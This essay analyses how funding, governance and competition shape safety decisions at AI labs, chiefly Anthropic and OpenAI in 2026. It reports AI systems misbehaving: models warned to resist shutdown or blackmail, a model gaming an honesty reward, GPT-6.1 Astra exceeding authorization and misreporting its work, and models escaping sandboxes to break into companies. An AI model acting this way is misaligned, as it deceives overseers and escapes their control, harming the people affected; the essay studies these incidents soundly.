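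A delay of a few months would not bankrupt Anthropic. It had almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. It then raised $93.5 billion by listing its shares, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), and another $26 billion from a group of large companies. Together, these sums could pay for the five largest computing deals for more than two years, even if the company had no revenue.

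Anthropic's share price is more vulnerable. Shortly after the listing, the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, which makes sense only if investors expect rapid growth to continue. On the second day of trading, the shares fell about 10% during a general decline in technology stocks, reducing the company's market value by roughly $130 billion. If postponing a model caused a fall of the same size, shareholders would lose more than a year's payments on the five largest deals.

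Amodei has also said he would like to borrow in the bond market, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). Debt would add fixed payments, and lenders can gain influence over a company that breaks the terms of a loan. In other industries, workplace safety has got worse after companies broke their loan terms.

Slowing research has a different financial effect from holding back a finished model. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and says customers want more computing power than it can supply, so if it did less research, it could sell some of the freed capacity at once. In the first half of 2026, it earned almost $7 for every dollar of computing power used to serve customers, while at least $5.9 billion of computing power went to training, research and internal use. An extra dollar of computing power used to serve customers would probably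 earn less than that average, but slower research could well raise profits for several months.

A lab that slowed its research would lose money later, if customers left for a rival with a better model. Computing bills therefore explain why labs are reluctant to delay releases better than they explain why labs are reluctant to slow research. The pressure not to slow research comes mainly from competitors, as in the race models, and from investors who have paid for future growth.

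### What Anthropic tells investors about the danger

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages in its S-1 to risk factors, the section that lists what could harm shareholders' investment. SpaceX used 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that AI could improve "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models." It also says models could resist being shut down or use blackmail to keep themselves running.

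Prospectuses normally contain long lists of warnings, because investors can sue over a danger that a company left out but rarely over one that it exaggerated. The 93 pages are therefore weak evidence of how much weight Anthropic gives these risks in its decisions. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety.

According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic described safety work in the draft as "resource-intensive", called its returns unclear, and said it competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds. A company that can't tell what an investment returns has a reason to cut it when money is tight, as some firms in the injury studies seem to have done. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it spends on safety.

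Anthropic also warns that its public mission may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at shareholders' expense. An investor who bought shares after reading this warning will find it harder to complain in court when the company holds back a model. According to the Greek business site newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, the company also warns that competitive pressure, rapid growth or the departure of senior people could instead pull it away from its mission.

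Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it won't slow the pace of development alone and will lose to rivals if it fails to make AI improve AI. This fits the race models, but it could also be an excuse, since a company that only wanted to grow would say the same.

Anthropic also wrote in the draft that building safe AI is a collective responsibility and "that the market will reward it." Amodei's reason for believing this, as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), is that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, safety helps sell models, and profit conflicts less with caution.

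The claim that the market rewards safety is plausible for failures that customers notice, but not for an unprecedented catastrophe, because customers can't see that it has become less likely. This may explain why Anthropic can believe the claim and still call the returns on safety spending unclear.

Two of the risk factors Anthropic lists give it selfish reasons to be careful. The first is that a serious accident at any frontier lab could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them, much as American nuclear operators believed about their own industry after Three Mile Island. For the second, The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning that it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense". More testing before release could avoid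 that expense. This second factor encourages precautions against faults that can be found in time to fix them, but gives the company less reason to guard against a danger that would appear only once.

### Who can overrule commercial pressure

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct" and the company's stated purpose, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. They may therefore give up profit for safety without breaking their duty to shareholders. The law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and a board that released a model after an honest discussion of its dangers would almost certainly have met the standard. In Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, so someone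 who fears a catastrophe but owns no shares cannot.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares. If so, the discount didn't stop Anthropic from selling them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. Anthropic had told buyers that its mission might cost them money and that they would have almost no say. Investors may have been willing to pay for restraint, or they may not have expected much of it.

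The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. They also don't run the company day to day. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them with people who would overrule him. That could take longer than the release, so the trust's power is better suited to correcting the company's course over several years than to stopping one dangerous model.

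Anthropic's seven founders control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so four of them can outvote all public shareholders combined. The share expires some time after fewer than three founders remain. According to Mowshowitz, the founders can also overrule the trust if employees side with them, and he thinks the trust serves good corporate governance more than AI safety. The trustees would then have the least power when it mattered most, in a dispute where both the founders and the staff wanted to go ahead.

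The founders' control means that investors can't force them to hurry or to slow down. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board has a safety and risk committee. The company has also used an exemption from the stock exchange's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the nominations and governance committee. The structure thus relies heavily on the judgment of a few people who have worked together for years. They might resist commercial pressure well, but they might also share blind spots.

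OpenAI's rules look stricter than Anthropic's on paper. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, and a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general obtained, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. That is stronger than a duty to balance profit against other interests, although Axios considered Anthropic's legal status a "bigger deal" than OpenAI's foundation. However, the duty applies only once directors accept that a decision concerns safety. A committee of the foundation can halt a release, but nothing obliges it to conclude that a model is too dangerous, and nearly the same people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards at the time of the change.

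In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had every right to do so and no duty to make money for shareholders, but Altman was back five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, other investors, and staff who held valuable equity. The episode shows that a board can lose despite its formal power if the people who supply a lab's money and labour threaten to leave. It doesn't show that staff or investors would always oppose a decision based on safety, because the board had not said that it dismissed Altman over a dangerous model.

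Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, one of the three former OpenAI researchers who wrote about competition and safety in 2019, had talked with Anthropic about the trust's design. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she was asked whether it could happen at Anthropic and said, "Yes, I think we could."

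Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI belong to larger companies under ordinary corporate control. Those companies' directors answer to shareholders, but courts give them wide freedom to spend on safety if they can connect it to the company's long-term interests. In practice, the founders have a lot of control. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half at Alphabet, Google's parent company. SpaceX's stock market listing in June 2026 concentrated power in Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

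A founder with that much power could hold back a dangerous model whatever the financial loss, but no outside trust could force him to. Founder control can shield a company from investors who want more caution, as well as from those who want it to cut corners. According to The Straits Times, shareholder activists raised concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns.

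### Staff and founders as owners

Anthropic's listing made thousands of its employees millionaires on paper. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and a ban on early sales prevents existing shareholders from selling all their shares for up to 180 days, according to extraETF's *Anthropic IPO 2026* (2026). While the ban lasts, they lose money if the share price falls and can't avoid the loss by selling. Anthropic will also publish its first reports as a listed company during this period, and the airline and injury studies suggest that companies may be most careless when they are close to a target.

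An engineer who owns shares in a lab may lose money by reporting a fault in its model, though the effect on any one person is easy to exaggerate. If an employee owns $5 million of shares and delaying the model's release would cut the share price by 2%, the employee would lose $100,000, a substantial sum but a small part of the holding. An employee who thinks the fault could cause a disaster also has a financial reason to report it, because a disaster would cost them far more. Equity is more likely to influence the decision when the evidence is ambiguous and everyone involved would prefer to believe that the model is fine.

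Dario Amodei, one of the seven founders, holds about 245 million shares, including some options, so the fall in the share price on the second day of trading reduced the value of his stake by about $2.4 billion. All seven founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. A founder with $20 billion in equity would keep $4 billion, and few people would live differently if they kept the full $20 billion.

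The pledge weakens the selfish reason to raise the share price but adds an unselfish one. A founder who believes his donations will save lives will want a higher share price so that he can give more. Anthropic's plan to give 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund works the same way. Some employees also receive votes on special matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have given up the most personal gain have the most say. These arrangements change what the money is for, but they don't make it depend on safety, as a bonus linked to overdue safety tests would.

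### How much computing power goes to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures showing that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week, July 13 to 20, went to safety, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. If the 6% figure includes that research, safety's share of the remaining research must have been below 6%. For example, if AI-run research used a quarter of the computing power, safety's share of the rest was 4%.

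Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally. If a tenth of the research computing power served both purposes equally, counting half of that tenth as safety work would raise the safety share from 6% to 11%. But work that Anthropic counted as mainly about safety may also have made its models more useful, as training on people's judgments did, so 6% may not be a minimum.

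If the sample week was typical of the first half of 2026, 6% of the $5.9 billion of computing power for training, research and internal use would be roughly $360 million, or about 2% of the company's revenue. The 6% and the $5.9 billion may not cover exactly the same categories of computing. The estimate also leaves out salaries and, presumably, the filters that check customers' requests, since those run while the company is serving customers.

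These numbers can't be ranked against those of Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI, because labs have no common way of counting. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) proposed a definition in November but stressed that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect one. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research be classified as something else. That is sensible for a limit on capability research, because companies would have a strong incentive to relabel it. But the same rule would understate what careful labs do if it were used to measure safety effort.

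In 2023, OpenAI promised safety research 20% of the computing power it had already secured, rather than a share of each year's research. A lab could keep such a promise in full while its safety share shrank. If its computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would have almost 16 times as much after three years, and a fifth of the original amount would be 1.3% of the new total. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work in May 2024 without having published how much computing power the team had received.

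Data on staff and money are even scarcer. Anthropic did not give its safety spending in the draft prospectus, and the headline figures from OpenAI's 2025 accounts don't list safety spending separately. Headcounts are also becoming less informative. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, almost six for every employee.

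### Why 6% doesn't settle the question

Safety research can be a small share of a lab's computing budget because spending on capability research is high. Suppose a lab spends $10 million on computing power for safety research and $157 million for capability research in one week, which makes the safety share 6%. If a large training run then ends and capability spending falls to $40 million a week, the share rises to 20%, although the lab is doing no more safety work. Because the share can change this much when a training run ends, one week in July is a small sample.

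Safety research may also be limited more by researchers' time and ideas than by chips. Designing an experiment that would catch a deceptive model can take a skilled researcher months but little computing power, whereas training a larger model takes a great deal of it. If good ideas are the bottleneck, doubling the computing power for safety research would achieve little. But if safety researchers are waiting for chips, safety's low share of computing power is a serious warning. Someone inside the company could easily find out by asking them how long their experiments spend in the queue.

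The share also doesn't measure how fast a lab is moving. Anthropic's 6% is close to the 5% that Gan assumed for labs in a race, and in his model a speed limit shared by all labs reduced the danger far more than a fivefold increase in that share. On those assumptions, a lab's budget could appear generous while the lab was still moving much too fast.

Even so, devoting only 6% of research computing power to safety is hard to reconcile with a belief that safety is Anthropic's main bottleneck. The company could quadruple that share and still have about three-quarters of the computing power left for other research.

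Anthropic also says, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it would expect its numbers to change if labs coordinated on the pace of development. The numbers include measures of how much research AI carries out and how well people oversee it, so the remark isn't specifically about the safety share. But it implies, more directly than the figure does, that competition affects how the company now divides its effort, as the race models predict. If the company had already chosen the best division for everyone, it would have no need to change it when labs coordinated.

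### The price of openness

Critics can argue about Anthropic's 6% because Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* includes a list of reasons to doubt the company, drawn up by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Among them are the spending on computing power and the fact that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, a figure Anthropic released itself. A lab that publishes nothing gives its critics no such material, so comparing labs by the number of embarrassing facts on record would punish disclosure and could encourage other labs to keep quiet.

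Anthropic has been only partly open about an important question, how much AI is speeding up its own research. It gave METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, access to internal data and staff to assess this. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

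Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that redacting details makes the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would increase the danger by helping other developers go faster. Both reasons may be sincere, but either would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell whether the decision was made for safety or business reasons.

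If every lab disclosed the same information, none would be penalized for going first. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work, sort it into categories and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company without a limit uses 66% of its computing power for capability research. With a limit, it uses 20% for that research and 51% to serve customers. Companies trying to evade a limit could defeat the basic method, but the paper estimates that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to detect a cut from 66% to 20%, but it would be of little use for checking a safety share of about 6%.

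## What labs did when safety would cost them time or revenue

A lab's decisions about particular models are better evidence of how much weight it gives to danger than its safety budget is, because caution in these decisions means giving up time or revenue. But the known decisions aren't a fair sample. Companies publicize their sacrifices, employees and journalists expose shortcuts, and nobody outside hears about a test that a manager quietly dropped. Counting cautious decisions against shortcuts would therefore prove little, but the details can show which risks a lab has given up time or revenue to avoid, and roughly how much it gave up.

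### Releases that went ahead

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could converse by voice, one day before Google's developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. Proper testing might have delayed the launch by a few weeks. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company later rated the model's risk as low in three categories and medium in the fourth, so the hurry probably did no harm. But the tests concerned exotic risks, and a company that plans its launch before testing will find it hard to act on a bad result.

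OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 involved a more ordinary risk. It made ChatGPT so agreeable that it praised bad ideas and encouraged users' doubts and anger. A week later, OpenAI said that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off before the release, but that its standard evaluations had looked good and users in a trial had liked the new version. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it and called the release a mistake.

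OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, so greed explains its decision less well than how it weighed the evidence. It had measurements showing that users approved of the model, while its testers had only a hunch that something was wrong. After users complained publicly, OpenAI corrected the mistake within days. A model with hidden aims might also please users in a trial, and nobody would complain until much later.

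Google and xAI have released models before publishing the safety reports that usually accompany them. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a report. Google called the release experimental and published a report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. These reports cover whether a model could help users with weapons, as well as its everyday faults. Writing up finished tests takes little time, so a late report may mean that the tests were incomplete or only that the company saw no benefit in hurrying, and outsiders can't tell which.

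Disclosing an accident can also cost a lab money, because it can lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. During a cybersecurity test in May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Google disclosed this on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta announced on August 5 that its Muse model had broken into another company's system, and blamed a wrongly configured test environment. Google may have needed time to investigate, but ordinary commercial incentives could also explain why it stayed silent for four months, until a newspaper asked.

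### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies write safety policies partly to avoid making such choices under deadline pressure. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back dangerous models until it had matching safeguards. The policy's first serious test came in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the model did better than its predecessors at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model would be a real help to a terrorist, so the company released it with tighter security, stronger defences against users who try to trick it, and extra filters.

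The risk was exotic, and no attack had occurred that might have frightened the company into acting. But Anthropic, which was then earning more than $2 billion a year, avoided a conflict between safety and sales. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers," and said the company had tried to prepare early. Anthropic argues that its safety policy gave it an economic reason to finish its safeguards on time, since it would otherwise have had nothing new to sell. Managers are much more likely to notice a threat to a release date than a remote danger, and the policy linked the two.

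This arrangement is weak because the company can also change the policy. In 2023, Anthropic promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, the danger level at which it later released Opus 4, it would define the next level, ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the policy in force in May 2025 no longer contained the promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define which capabilities would require ASL-4. That version still lacked the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the original had promised. Writing those tests would have taken researchers' time, and might have delayed Opus 4 if they were hard to design. The omission left the company without tests it had once thought necessary, though it doesn't show that Opus 4 was too dangerous to release.

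The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

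The clause means OpenAI need not lose business by being much stricter than a reckless rival. This sacrifices little safety if the danger depends only on the least careful lab, as in Polborn's model, but it lets one company's carelessness spread if every additional unsafe system adds to the danger. OpenAI would have to judge which is true when the stricter answer would lose it customers.

In February 2026, Anthropic went further and dropped its policy's central promise not to train a more powerful model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safeguards were adequate. Keeping that promise might have meant stopping while others continued. Kaplan told TIME that a halt by Anthropic would not help anyone, and that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Under the new policy, the company would still consider delaying if its leaders thought that it was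 ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

In race models, Kaplan's reason is the one that leads competitors to join a race they would all rather avoid, and the risks in question were exotic. He may still be right that a lone halt would achieve little. The company's critics can reply that every lab could say the same, and that a promise that lapses when rivals speed up offers no protection in the situation it was meant for.

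### Models held back

Anthropic made its earliest known sacrifice before it had any product. It had trained the first version of Claude by mid-2022, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its motive was an exotic concern, that a release would speed up the AI race. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and became widely known, while Claude reached the public the following March. The head start Anthropic gave up may have been worth billions, though nobody could have known that in 2022, and the race began within months anyway.

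Anthropic had much more at stake in 2026, when it kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, mainly because of the model's skill at hacking. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post sharply critical of the company, reports that CEO Dario Amodei later said Anthropic gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Amodei has the most reason to make the sacrifice look large. Anthropic also lacked the computing power to meet demand, so the delay may have lost it fewer sales than it would have lost a company with spare capacity.

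Cyberattacks happen every day, so they are a more familiar risk than loss of control, although an AI able to attack thousands of systems at once could do unprecedented damage. Anthropic began to hold Mythos back in the same month that it dropped its promise to stop unconditionally. It was apparently still willing to delay a model, but it had kept the decision for itself, and it chose to delay when it was ahead. Similarly, in Armstrong's model, a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows.

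In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a nearly finished model it had planned to launch in October and build into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, describes internal tests in which the model did more than users had authorized and sometimes misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." The decision left OpenAI without a new model just before its developer conference.

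The case shows that OpenAI will give up a launch date after a bad result, which it had little time to do with GPT-4o. It is weaker evidence about exotic risks. An agent that exceeds its instructions and lies about its work is dangerous if it becomes powerful enough to escape control, but it is also a bad product that business customers would soon complain about. The decision also cost OpenAI only some weeks of extra revenue from an improved version, because the original GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

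Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. In a less flattering response to the essay, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice. The known cases fit his description better than they fit a company that always or never puts safety first.

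### Six weeks or three days

Amodei announced the most disputed of these decisions in the same essay, on November 30, 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI.

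Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. If a new model would raise Anthropic's annual revenue of about $67 billion by 20%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $1.5 billion in revenue. That is roughly four times its half-year spending on computing power for safety research, as estimated from a sample week in July.

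The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, measured the delay differently. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports a median estimate from the group's model that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When pretraining starts in January, the company will use any better methods its researchers have found by then, so the model will be more capable than one started in November. The group estimates that this cancels more than 90% of the six-week delay.

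Amodei and the AI Futures Project can therefore both be right. A delay may cost a company a lot of money and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, but it can still reduce the danger if Anthropic uses it well. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and is moving over 100 more employees to safety work, after dozens of earlier transfers. A hundred people are only about 2% of its staff, but they include senior technical leaders whom its capability teams will miss.

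A second measure attracted less attention but may do more for safety. When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei describes the rule as an experiment. It slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next, and the delays can add up over several generations. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule throughout an AI takeoff would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Because Anthropic can still sell the new model during the wait, the rule costs little revenue at first, probably less than the first measure does.

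Both measures are hard to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule for November, and that the company alone decides when its preparations are good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides which work counts as that and which counts as capability research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham.

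Anthropic's S-1 gives some independent reason to believe in the delay. The company had already told investors in that filing that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company rescheduled something. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* notes that Anthropic also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

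But the prospectus doesn't prove that the original date was realistic. Outside evaluators with access to Anthropic's records could confirm when the company had reserved chips for the training run and what it used them for instead. Amodei says such evaluators have begun work at the company. Mowshowitz thinks they don't have the full employee-like access the labs promised, partly because the labs want to protect trade secrets.

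### What the share price can tell

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, to $106.45. This is weak evidence that the market rewards restraint, or that labs need not rush to please shareholders, because several other things pushed the price up at the same time. The index company MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, and funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports that the price had already risen roughly 11% the Friday before. *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网, adds that several investment banks had just begun to recommend the stock, with price targets of up to $135. It also attributes part of the rise to the essay, which it says eased some investors' worries about how the company develops its models.

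The delay was also already public, because the prospectus had disclosed it five weeks earlier, before the shares began trading. The best time to measure investors' reaction would have been the day they first learned of the delay, but there was no share price then. We can conclude only that the announcement did not cause a fall large enough to outweigh the good news. An unexpected delay to a finished product, after a bad quarter and without support from index funds, would be a much harder test.

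### Did the incidents make labs more careful?

If labs neglect exotic risks because those risks produce no feedback, they should become more careful once something visibly goes wrong. The summer of 2026 provides a rough test. In July, OpenAI models got out of a sealed test environment, or sandbox, onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. Anthropic then searched 141,000 of its own test runs and announced on July 30 that Claude had broken into three organizations.

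The table lists what the two companies held back in 2026, before and after these disclosures.

| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview |
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos |
| April | Anthropic | All changes to its training environments, for about a month |
| April to early summer | Anthropic | Most new product features |
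| **July** | **Both** | **Disclosed break-ins by their models** |
| August | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models |
| August | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training tasks, the latter for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks |

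OpenAI's behaviour fits the prediction well. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after the escape. The September pause followed its trigger even more directly. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that on September 20 a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the model reached another company's chatbot. Nobody seems to have been harmed, yet OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days and resumed only after cutting them off from the internet.

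Unlike NASA, which took comfort when its damaged O-rings didn't cause a disaster, OpenAI treated the escape as a near-disaster despite the lack of damage. Amodei responded to another company's accident in the same way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), he warned that a similar but more capable swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier lab to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

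Anthropic's restraint began before any public incident, which a simple version of the feedback account can't explain. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what prompted the restraint. In February, engineers noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to an imaginary reviewer and gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty, so they reverted to an earlier version. By spring, the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of the tasks it was using. It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old work.

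These measures responded to feedback that only insiders could see. Anthropic admits that its security push had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the July incidents occurred. Human reviewers had also dismissed some of the automated warnings about training tasks as false alarms. As the feedback account predicts, Anthropic was more careful in areas where it had already seen trouble.

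We can't tell from the dates whether the incidents alone caused the later caution, because AI was also becoming more capable. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes OpenAI's first slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that the forthcoming Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Amodei said he wrote his September essay because of the break-in and the speed at which AI was improving AI. He says no incident prompted the delay to pretraining. That may be true of the immediate decision, but a month after the July disclosures, his company had written that they made stronger security more urgent.

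Politics may also have played a part. The day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, OpenAI announced that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Public interest also affects what companies reveal. Anthropic described its April freeze in detail only on August 31, after the incidents had made such caution newsworthy. Outsiders who counted announcements would therefore have overestimated how sharply behaviour changed.

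Neither company stopped selling new models. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 11, less than four weeks after announcing its first slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and two more models in November, ten days before its shares began trading. Training pauses may also have cost the companies fairly little at the time, if they could use the idle chips to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra left OpenAI so short of computing power that it closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers.

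The new precautions also mostly address the kind of failure that occurred. OpenAI isolated its training systems, and both companies added monitoring to catch agents that try to escape. These steps would help against a loss of control but do little about a novel pathogen, for which there has been no comparable scare. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4 show that a lab can act on such a risk without a prior incident, but Anthropic was able to add them without delaying a product.

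OpenAI now says its stricter requirements slow releases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates the change from the July break-in and says models must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. If research on near misses applies here, the requirements will be tested after a long period without trouble, when someone proposes restoring internet access during training to save time.

### A common rule or an advantage

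Amodei's September essay set out three steps. The first was to admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing and OpenAI soon promised too. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and the third was for governments to seek similar agreements worldwide. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, he also wanted the American government to grant a legal waiver so that labs could cooperate. Around the same time, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals.

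In November, both companies proposed lasting limits on the same day. Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block dangerous models and make labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other labs to say the same.

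A company would ask for such rules if it feared catastrophe but couldn't afford to slow down alone, or if it wanted to burden its competitors. If testing, evaluators and waiting periods cost $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue, but 40% of revenue for a challenger that takes in $500 million. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Amodei's proposed law, which would apply only to labs at or near the frontier. Smaller firms would be exempt only until they became serious competitors, when they would most need the money.

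A speed limit also affects companies differently depending on whether they are ahead or behind. It protects a leader from being overtaken and gives a company that is behind some relief from the leader's progress. Anthropic's interest in delay doesn't appear only when it is losing, since it held Mythos back earlier in 2026, when by its own account it was months ahead. Mowshowitz thinks it then struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, when customers disliked several of its models and Astra impressed them, so a cynic could see its call for a slower pace as a request for time to recover.

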